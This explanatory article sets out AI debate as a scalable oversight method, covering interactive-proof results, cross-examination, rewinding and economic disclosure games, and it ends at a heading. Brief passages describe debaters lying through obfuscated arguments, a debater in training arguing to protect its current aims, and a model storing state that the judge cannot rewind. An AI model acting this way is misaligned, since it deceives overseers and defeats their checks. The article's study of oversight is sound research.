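# Interactive proofs and economic persuasion games as models of AI debate

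## What is AI debate, and what must a model of it explain?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and each debater earns a reward when the judge accepts its side. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when the people supplying it have limited skill and time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since analysed it with tools from two fields that developed separately. Complexity theory studies how much computation it takes to answer a question, and the economics of persuasion studies what a decision-maker can learn from people with something to gain.

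### The protocol

The simplest version has two debaters, whom the literature usually names Alice and Bob, and runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

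The judge works from a plain instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater concedes because they see nothing more they could say to change the judge's mind.

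The debaters never list every consideration relevant to the choice. All the possible points and counterpoints form a huge tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is informative because each debater has picked the reply that hurts the opponent's case most, much as a Go novice can tell from the score of one game which of two professionals is stronger. But the path can mislead the judge if a debater misses a strong reply. If Bob had not known about the expedited service, the judge would have settled on Alaska for a bad reason.

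Debate is primarily a way to produce a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. When a person gives the score directly, the system learns to produce what that person approves of, including errors that the person cannot see. An opponent that is rewarded for exposing those errors should make the score more accurate. After training, users can stop the protocol after the second step and take the answer, because a system trained against an opponent should already give answers that survive attack. Irving and colleagues also proposed self-play, in which one model argues both sides, so that neither debater outclasses the other and each improves as its opponent does. Developers have begun to train models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained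 a single Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack the solutions, using a weaker judge that did not change during training.

Many experiments alter the second step. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one. In the original game nobody has to lie, and both debaters may back the same answer. Assigning sides lets researchers count how often the truth wins. If an honest debater could beat every possible liar, honesty would be the best strategy for a debater free to choose. A high average win rate against one particular liar is much weaker evidence that honesty is the best strategy.

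The proposal rests on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. If it is, they hope that well-trained debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can get close to such play, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

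Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to identify a digit from a few of the picture's bright pixels. Given six at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest debater won 88.9% of these games, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. This suggests that much of the honest debater's advantage came from making the liar commit to one digit. The debaters chose their moves by a search with full access to the judge, so the result comes close to showing what strong play achieves in this small game.

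The setting favoured honesty in one respect, since a liar could pick misleading pixels but could not forge them. But the rules also hurt the honest side. Successful lies tended to claim the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so nobody could refute an "8" by showing a blank where an 8 would have a stroke.

### What a formal model has to predict

The claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" is too vague to prove or disprove. A formal model specifies who knows what, which statements the debaters can make, and how the judge reaches a verdict from their exchange. We can then derive which answer wins when both debaters play well, and under what conditions that answer is correct.

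One reason to want such a model is that experiments cannot yet test the most important case, debate between superhuman AIs. Carro and colleagues report that tests with human and AI judges have produced mixed results. Geoffrey Irving, who now works on the alignment of superintelligence at a research organisation called Resolution, argued in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that mixed results from today's systems are a poor guide to much stronger ones. He said current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial back-and-forth, while people can keep a debate going for dozens. A superhuman debater would not have this limitation, and theorists can work out on paper what its debates should look like.

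*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument that a company might one day make to show that an AI system trained by debate is safe to use for research inside the company. The argument requires the debate protocol to meet two conditions. First, when both debaters play their best responses, both must be honest, so that no dishonest answer would earn more. Second, this must remain true for debaters with realistic limits on computation, because a debater can't use a refutation that would take too long to find. Otherwise, training will never arrive at the honest outcome.

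Even a model that meets both requirements describes best play, which training only approximates. Irving and colleagues worried from the start about a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the ability to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then lose to the first debater that goes back to lying. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for a bound on errors at approximate equilibrium and evidence that training has reached such an equilibrium, which a theorem about perfect debaters provides only in part.

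### The basic concepts

Complexity theorists sort questions by how the resources needed to answer them grow with the length of the question. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. One example is whether a given number is prime. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which an algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. For example, it may be hard to find a way to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but it is easy to check a colouring once someone has found it. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a cap on the number of moves. Each class contains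 the one before it, and complexity theorists generally believe that each is strictly larger.

Irving and colleagues use the three classes to rank forms of supervision by strength. P corresponds to tasks where people can give the right answer themselves, and NP to tasks where they can only recognise a good answer. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, because with optimal play it lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in that class. They stress that this is an analogy and do not expect real training to reach PSPACE.

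Economists start from beliefs. A prior is the probability that a judge gives to a claim before hearing any argument, and Bayesian updating is the rule for revising it. Suppose that the judge in the vacation debate thinks it an even bet that the passport will arrive in time. Bob produces a reassuring email from the passport office. If such an email turns up in 80% of the cases in which the passport arrives and in 20% of the cases in which it does not, the judge's new probability is

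(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The arithmetic is easy, but the 80% and the 20% are harder to determine, because Bob chose to show the email and might have hidden a worrying one. The judge needs to know how likely Bob would be to show this email in each case, which depends on Bob's strategy.

Both fields therefore need game theory. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, as in a bet between two people. The value of the game is the result that each player can guarantee whatever the other does. In rock-paper-scissors, with ties replayed, it is an even chance of winning, which either player can secure by choosing at random. In debate it is convenient to count the value as Alice's probability of winning:

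v = max over Alice's strategies of min over Bob's strategies of Pr(Alice wins).

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite two-player zero-sum games the order of max and min makes no difference if players may randomise. The result also holds when the rewards add up to a constant other than zero. Kenton and colleagues polled their judge eight times on each debate and gave Alice the share of votes in favour and Bob the rest. These rewards always sum to one, so the equilibria are the same as in a zero-sum version of the game.

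A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-move debate about where to go on vacation, Alice names a destination, then Bob names one, and the judge can reliably rank any two. Alice names the best destination, because Bob would answer any other choice with a better one and win. Bob then has no winning reply, so neither debater can gain by switching strategies.

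When players hold private information, economists usually use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Each player must act optimally given its beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayesian updating wherever that rule applies. For example, a used-car seller may or may not have a clean inspection report. If sellers with clean reports always show them, a buyer who sees no report is right to suspect the car, and that suspicion gives sellers with clean reports a reason to show them. Bayesian updating doesn't apply when a player does something that the equilibrium strategies never call for. The modeller can then partly choose what the other players believe, and one game can have several equilibria that differ greatly in how honest the players are.

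### Two traditions

Models of debate from complexity theory, or proof models, treat the judge as a limited algorithm, the "verifier", that checks claims from stronger parties. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines and to work by Feige and Kilian in 1997 on rival provers who talk to a judge in private. Theorists look for protocols with two properties. Completeness means that an honest debater can make a true claim win. Soundness means that no debater can make a false claim win against a competent opponent, except with small probability. If a debater, Alice, defends the claim, the value of the game should be close to 1 when the claim is true and close to 0 when it is false. Human judgement enters these models as an oracle, which the judge can query for the answer to a single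 small question. Li and colleagues point out that all earlier theoretical work on debate in this line treats the oracle as a black box, which leaves out how a person arrives at an answer.

In the economists' models, or persuasion models, the judge is a "receiver" with a prior, who knows that the debaters want to win and takes this into account when interpreting their statements. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the main strands of this work. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk, meaning messages that nobody can check, that a party can send whatever the truth is, and that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. Milgrom (1981) studied the disclosure of hard evidence, which a party can withhold but not forge. His central result is unravelling, in which the judge treats silence as bad news until the parties have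 disclosed everything. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's Bayesian persuasion (2011), a party commits in advance to a test whose result the judge will see. Bergemann and Morris (2019) brought much of this work together under the name "information design". None of these papers was written to model AI debate, so applying them to it requires deciding which kind of message a debater's statement is.

A judge may fail because the answer is too hard to compute or because the judge lacks facts that someone else has. Irving and colleagues used the second problem as a proxy for the first. They had no debaters who could reason better than the judge, so they proposed testing debate with debaters who knew more than the judge.

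The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with an international group of backers, has asked economists whether the two lines of theory agree about debate. It asks how optimal information revelation by AI systems with their own objectives interacts with debate protocols, and under what assumptions the protocols fail. UK AISI also raises a complication that has little precedent in economics, which is that training can change a debater's aims in response to what it says. A debater that knows it is in training may therefore argue in whatever way protects its current aims. The agenda also includes the question of whether models of limited rationality other than limits on computation would predict different equilibria.

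The funding has so far only partly addressed these questions. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, Bergemann and Morris are among the first grant holders, with a project on mechanism and information design. The announcement describes work on how AI systems adapt to users' preferences and what they should remember or forget, but does not mention debate.

The fund's parallel list for complexity theorists, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, mostly requests better protocols and tighter bounds. One item would also fit on the economists' list. An AI system may offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source, and a judge who counts them separately will be too confident. UK AISI asks what form of independence the soundness proofs require, and how anyone could tell in practice whether it holds.

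## How can a judge with little computing power decide a hard question?

A judge can settle questions far too hard for it to solve alone if stronger parties do the work and leave it something small to check. How hard the questions can be depends on whether the judge hears from one party or from two opposed ones, and on how long they may talk.

### From one adviser to a long debate

Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. A judge working alone on a question q computes H(q), and can settle the questions in P. An adviser can help by supplying a piece of evidence, x. The answer is then yes whenever some x passes the judge's check:

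∃x: H(q, x) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and in the map-colouring example, x is the colouring. Questions of this form make up NP. This kind of help is not enough when a good answer has to survive every possible reply. For example, nobody can prove that a move in Go wins just by pointing at it.

An opponent can supply the replies. If Alice states x and Bob answers with y, Alice is right when

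∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

where ∀ means "for every". She needs a statement that no reply of Bob's can defeat. Every further statement adds another symbol, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. If the number of statements is fixed, the debate can settle one level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that starts with P and NP. If the number may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can settle everything in PSPACE:

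∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … : H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

This is the main theorem of the 2018 paper, and it assumes optimal play and a judge whose algorithm suits the problem. Irving and colleagues prove it in two lines by citing a textbook result, that every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a formula of this kind. The textbook result rests on repeated halving, which also works directly as a debate:

1. Take a question that some algorithm can answer with S bits of memory, where S is polynomial in the question's length. The memory can be in about 2^S different states. An algorithm that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so one that halts does so within about 2^S steps.
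2. Alice claims that the algorithm answers yes. In other words, it gets from its starting state to a "yes" state within 2^S steps. She states what the memory contains halfway through.
3. Her claim now has two halves, from the start to the midpoint and from the midpoint to the end. Bob picks the half that he says is false.
4. Alice states the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and so on. After about S rounds a single step of the algorithm remains, and the judge checks it.

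If the true answer is yes, Alice can report the real midpoints, so both halves are true in every round and Bob has nothing false to pick. If the true answer is no, at least one half is false whatever midpoint Alice invents, so Bob can always pick a false half and finish on a false step. Each round takes S bits from Alice and one bit from Bob, so the debate has polynomial length.

Debate can't decide questions outside PSPACE either, because an algorithm can work out who would win by exploring the tree of possible debates one branch at a time and reusing the same memory for each branch. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge runs in polynomial time, debate can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE.

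### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate halving with an example about counting primes. The 6 primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are 7. In each round she splits the disputed range in two and gives a count for each half. The judge checks that the counts add up to her previous figure, and Bob picks the half whose count is false.

| Round | Disputed claim | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob picks |
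|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 15–16 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four rounds the judge only has to check whether 15 is prime, and it isn't, because it is 3 × 5. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she couldn't have removed it, because her counts have to add up. If she had said 6 at the start, all her later counts could have been true and Bob would have lost.

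Each round halves the range, so a debate about 2^n numbers takes n rounds. For n = 100 there are about 10^30 numbers, and the judge does 100 additions and tests one number for primality. The debaters need much more computation, because Bob has to know which of Alice's counts are wrong. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10^15 for n = 100. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

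### Why not a single prover?

The alternating formula is much older than AI debate. In 1981, Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer showed that a theoretical computer that switches between "there exists" and "for every" choices can do in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary one can do in polynomial memory. The 2018 theorem is mathematically the same result, with debaters added. In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian found that two competing provers could settle PSPACE questions in fewer rounds than one prover needs in standard interactive proofs. Li and colleagues also mention work by Canetti and colleagues that used competing provers to delegate computations securely.

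Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, seems to make the opponent unnecessary. IP stands for interactive proof. The theorem shows that a judge who can toss coins can settle any PSPACE question by questioning one prover of unlimited computing power, even a dishonest one. The method turns the computation into polynomials, and the judge checks the prover's statements about them at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so the judge will almost certainly catch a lie.

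But this method needs the whole computation in explicit mathematical form, and nobody can write down a formula for whether a person would find a contract clause acceptable. The proof models treat such judgements as an oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false once computations may consult an arbitrary oracle. The halving argument still holds, because the judge only needs the oracle at the last step. Complexity theorists say that a result "relativizes" if it holds for every oracle, and UK AISI's alignment team regards relativizing as a requirement for any interactive proof relevant to AI safety.

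Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 of its clauses are, and only a human reader can tell whether a clause is acceptable. Alice claims that every clause is fine, but one is bad. A judge who reads 100 clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding the bad one. If Bob points to it, the judge needs to read only that clause to see that Alice is wrong.

### Debate between efficient debaters

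The 2018 theorem is of little use for training if the honest debater must do exponential work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore defined doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. As long as the honest debater follows the protocol, a true claim wins with probability at least c > 1/2 (completeness), and a false one wins with probability at most s < 1/2 (soundness). When the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, they achieve c = 1 and s = 0.

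Suppose the task takes T steps and S bits of memory, each question to the oracle is l bits long, and K measures how sensitive the task is to noise in human answers. The resources needed, up to constant factors, are as follows.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
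| Cross-examination with noisy answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the first two protocols, the honest debater does little more work than the task requires. Halving still takes the judge a lot of work if the task needs a lot of memory, because each of Alice's midpoints describes the entire memory. Cross-examination avoids this. Alice writes out every step of the computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits if there are a million steps. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier entries it depends on.

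Cross-examination means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate. A copy of Alice asked about step 500,000 doesn't know which other steps have come up, so it can't adjust its answer to fit the others. This is easy to arrange with language models, because the same model can be run again with the earlier messages removed from its input. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced the idea to debate in 2020. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of questions debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains the questions whose proofs may be exponentially long.

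The debaters also need to know what people would say, but they predict this from their training, so only the judge's queries go to real people. If people's answers are consistent, the human effort per debate therefore stays constant however long the task becomes.

In return, the method covers fewer questions than the 2018 theorem. It applies to tasks for which a person could in principle check the whole argument by reading a record of polynomial length. Alice may produce the solution herself, such as a plan with a step-by-step justification, but a person must be able to assess each step. The theorems also assume that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems.

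### When human answers are noisy

Different people may answer the same question differently, so a realistic oracle says yes with some probability. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task. For example, suppose a contract of 1,000 clauses passes only if a reader approves every one. The contract always passes if readers are certain to approve each clause, but only 37% of the time if they approve each with probability 99.9%.

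Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a small change in the oracle can change the result. A task is K-Lipschitz if, for any other oracle,

change in the probability of a final "yes" < K × largest change in the probability of any single answer.

The contract has a K of about 1,000. If three people read each clause and the majority decides, K falls to about 35, because the decision on a clause is now wrong only if at least two of its readers are wrong.

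In the protocol for noisy answers, Alice goes through the task step by step. Whenever a step calls for human judgement, she states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then draw the answer together by each contributing a random number between 0 and 1, adding the two, and keeping only the fractional part. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer counts as yes. Neither debater can rig the draw if the other's number is random. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then asks many people that one question. Bob wins if Alice's probability was too far off and loses otherwise.

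In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see such a flaw.

An honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and the judge can raise this probability by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. The number of human answers grows with K² because the judge must detect errors of size about 1/K, and detecting an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. The protocol therefore saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. For the contract with one reader per clause, the protocol would take far more effort than reading the whole document.

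Even for insensitive tasks, the theorem describes how the required work grows but doesn't give a practical estimate of the total. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million human answers to the disputed question at K = 1.

### How little can the judge read?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read, a minimum they call the debate query complexity. For a question of n bits, they found that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomially long piece of advice that depends only on the length of the question. So a judge who reads only O(log n) bits can decide any problem that debate can settle at all.

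The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. For any debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide, the judge's procedure can be written as a circuit of m simple logic gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs or shows that the circuit's final output favours him. The judge reads log₂ m bits for Bob's pointer and three more for the gate's output and its two inputs.

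The judge can't do much better. A judge that makes k reads, choosing each based on the results of earlier ones, has fewer than 2^k places it could ever look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n reads. Choosing at random where to look barely helps, since the judge still needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads.

For a question of a million bits, the paper gives a lower bound of around 20 reads. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has n² gates for an n-bit question, or a trillion in this case, the upper bound is 43 reads. Both numbers are small, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper lists as an open problem whether limited debaters could manage with equally few reads.

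### Doing without the opponent

Debate's guarantees assume that the debater on the true side argues competently. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found this assumption worrying and looked for single-prover proofs that still work when the task involves an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown in 2025 that no fully general method exists, because some computations depend on every one of their oracle answers being right, and with only one prover, the judge would have to check them all.

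Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the task. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their most economical protocol for such tasks has three stages:

1. The prover carries out the whole task and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, after which it can't alter the record without detection.
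2. The prover uses a standard cryptographic proof to show that the recorded answers, if correct, lead to the claimed output. This stage doesn't involve the oracle.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that the judge's sample misses them all is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. The judge can lower this chance by repeating the check. For ε = 1%, one check takes 200 human answers, however long the task is. The cryptography protects the judge only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but the judge's work grows with the size of the task.

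Robustness is a demanding condition, and the 10,000-clause contract doesn't meet it because a single bad clause changes the verdict. With ε below 1/10,000, the judge would need more than 20,000 human answers, when 10,000 would cover every clause. Chen and colleagues suggest that tasks can often be made robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes but doesn't help with the contract, because a dishonest prover only has to falsify the answers of most readers of one clause, which is about one in 20,000 of all the answers. It is still not known which realistic tasks are robust.

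Chen and colleagues' other protocol needs only one oracle query and works if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A standard method converts a database into this form. It is hard to see how to do the same when the oracle is a person, because the judge must be able to query the polynomial at points that don't correspond to any real question.

In October 2026, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a related method that removed the need for cryptography. A judge who controls the computer on which a model runs can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model's answer to one question then can't depend on the others, much as with the separate copies in cross-examination. The protocol holds against provers with unlimited computing power and still needs only about 1/ε oracle queries. In a test on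 computations with up to 67 million calls to a digit classifier, the judge made a median of about 76 calls. At the largest sizes, however, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation. The task must still be robust, and the guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind.

### What does the second debater add?

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, asked whether a judge can verify an AI system's output without learning the confidential data behind it. While showing that this is impossible in general, they proved that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a single-prover argument. The judge runs the algorithm of the honest opponent, Bob, and uses it to answer the prover, Alice. The resulting argument keeps the debate's completeness and soundness, and the judge's running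 time and number of oracle queries are each the sum of the original judge's and Bob's.

In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent saves the judge from redoing the task. An honest Bob does about as much work as the original task takes, so a judge who played Bob itself would have to read all 10,000 clauses of the contract. An efficient opponent therefore doesn't let the judge settle anything it couldn't settle with more time and more human answers, but it does reduce the work of checking, even for tasks that aren't robust. This limit doesn't apply to the 2018 theorem, where an honest Bob may need exponential time and the opponent does extend what a judge with an oracle can decide.

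Chiesa and colleagues also describe a method that needs neither an honest opponent nor the robustness condition. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, so a single prover can show that its record contains only genuine answers. This saves the judge's time, but if the oracle is a person, that person has to answer and sign every question in the task. Debate avoids that labour because the debaters predict most of the answers.

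A judge could also delegate Bob's job to another AI system, but the collapse result assumes that Bob follows a known, honest algorithm, and there is no guarantee that a trained model does. Debate reduces how much the judge has to trust the model. In the deterministic protocols, a dishonest Bob can't defeat a true claim that Alice defends properly, because the judge checks whatever step he names. Bob could still let a false claim pass, so soundness depends on his having both a motive to find the error and the ability to find it. The zero-sum reward is meant to provide the motive. Doubly-efficient debate ensures the ability by covering only tasks in which Bob can check every step. On harder tasks, Alice may be able to use an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into steps such that neither debater can find the flawed one. A later protocol called prover-estimator debate tries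 to solve this problem.

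## What does a rational judge learn from rivals who hold hard evidence?

In the economists' disclosure games, the judge lacks facts rather than time. Each party chooses which pieces of its hard evidence to show. It can mislead the judge only by withholding some, so the judge has to decide what to infer from what a party doesn't show.

### How silence gives a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains unravelling with boxes of apples. Buyers can see how many apples a box could hold, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may put any true statement on the label or leave it blank.

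Suppose a box holds from zero to four apples, each number is equally likely, and buyers pay for the number they expect. If every seller left the label blank, buyers would expect two apples. A seller with three or four would then gain by saying so, and buyers would come to expect fewer than two apples in a box with a blank label.

| Step | Boxes that might have a blank label | Apples buyers expect in them | Sellers who now gain by labelling |
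|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | those with 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | those with 2 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | those with 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none |

Sellers leave the label blank only when the box is empty, so buyers learn the contents of every box. Vague labels don't help the seller either. If a seller writes "at least three apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly three, because a seller with four would have promised four. Buyers can infer this from the seller's incentives, even if they have never dealt with the seller before.

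Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman holds several facts, x, about a product of unknown quality θ. He chooses a report r(x), which may be vague but not false, and he wants the buyer's estimate of θ to be as high as possible. He could always reveal everything, so his report must do at least as well for him as full disclosure:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x

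Here E[θ | …] is the buyer's estimate given the information after the bar. Averaged over all possible facts, both sides equal the average quality, because a Bayesian buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. If the left side were larger for some facts, it would have to be smaller for others, and the inequality rules that out. The two sides are therefore equal, so the buyer ends up with the same estimate as if the salesman had revealed everything.

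The proof requires the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, including an unexpected one. Otherwise there is another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman never says anything informative.

### What unravelling requires

The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The party can't lie, and checking its statements costs nothing.
2. Showing evidence costs nothing.
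3. The party has the evidence, and the judge knows that it does.
4. The judge knows which conclusion the party wants.
5. The judge reads silence as bad news, and the party expects this.
6. The judge can take in everything the party shows.

Grossman said explicitly that the first two assumptions are narrow. To prove the value of their ulcer research to a patient, a doctor might have to give the patient four years of medical training. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, but nobody could check that. An AI debater with a proof that the judge can't follow has the same problem. Experimenters have studied whether people interpret silence as the fifth assumption requires.

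Milgrom relaxed the last assumption by considering a buyer who can absorb only k facts out of N. There is then an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a product's quality is the average of ten test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best three scores will typically be around 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73. A buyer who took them as representative would estimate the quality at 0.82. A rational buyer infers that the other seven scores lie below 0.73 and average about 0.36, which gives an overall estimate of 0.5. This estimate is right on average, but less accurate than if the buyer had seen all ten scores.

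### Can an opponent replace the judge's scepticism?

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. It finds that a strategically sophisticated judge who knows what facts might exist and what each party wants may not need competition, because unravelling already works with one party. Competition alone generally isn't enough for a judge who lacks this sophistication or knowledge, but it can make up for the lack if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

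Suppose two parties both know the true value of some quantity and can prove it. One wants the judge's estimate to be high and the other wants it low. The judge is credulous, believing whatever the parties prove and drawing no conclusions from silence. If the judge's estimate is too low, the first party gains by proving the true value, and if it is too high, the second party does, so the judge ends up with the correct estimate.

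This argument doesn't require the judge to know what each party wants, or even that some evidence is missing. But for every wrong conclusion, at least one party must prefer the truth, have proof of it and get the chance to present it, and the judge must recognise the proof. The proof models similarly require an opponent who can find the error in a false argument.

Under zero-sum rewards, one debater's win is the other's loss, but there can still be facts the judge would want to know that neither debater gains by revealing. Suppose the traveller in the vacation debate can afford neither Alaska nor Bali. If both debaters have already committed to their destinations, neither gains by mentioning this. A debater free to change its answer could propose somewhere cheaper, which is one reason to let debaters choose their own answers.

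### When the proof may not exist

Unravelling fails if a party may have nothing to show and can't prove that it has nothing, because a judge who hears nothing can't tell whether the party is hiding bad news or has no news. Ronald Dye introduced this case in 1985, and *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) starts from it. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) makes a similar point about a plaintiff and a defendant who argue over compensation. The unravelling argument "has no force" there because nobody can verify how much the two sides know.

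Take a quantity θ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Alice wants the judge's estimate of it to be as high as possible, and with probability p she holds proof of its exact value. She will show the proof if θ is above some threshold t and stay silent otherwise. The judge's estimate after silence averages over the two explanations:

s = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

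The first term in each bracket covers the cases where Alice has no proof, so θ averages 1/2. The second covers the cases where she hides a value below t, so θ averages t/2. At the threshold Alice must be indifferent between showing her proof and staying silent, so s = t. With p = 1/2 this gives

t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

Alice therefore shows values above 0.414, and when she is silent the judge estimates the value at 0.414. This is the most sceptical estimate the judge could justify, because the average value when Alice is silent would be higher under any other threshold. The judge's mean squared error is about 0.057. It would be 1/12, or about 0.083, if Alice never showed anything, and about 0.042 if she showed her proof whenever she had it.

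A credulous judge estimates the prior average of 0.5 whenever Alice is silent. Alice then hides everything below 0.5, and the error rises to 0.0625. The judge's estimates are also too high, averaging 0.5625 instead of 0.5. A rational judge's estimates are right on average, so Alice's selective silence makes them less precise but doesn't bias them.

Too much scepticism is worse still. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that Alice always has proof and so reads silence as 0. Alice will then show every proof she has, but half the time she has none, and the judge's estimate falls unjustifiably to 0. The error is about 0.167, twice the error if the judge heard no evidence. The judge therefore needs to know how likely Alice is to hold proof. The example approaches full unravelling only slowly as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, the judge still reads silence as 0.09.

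### Adding an opponent

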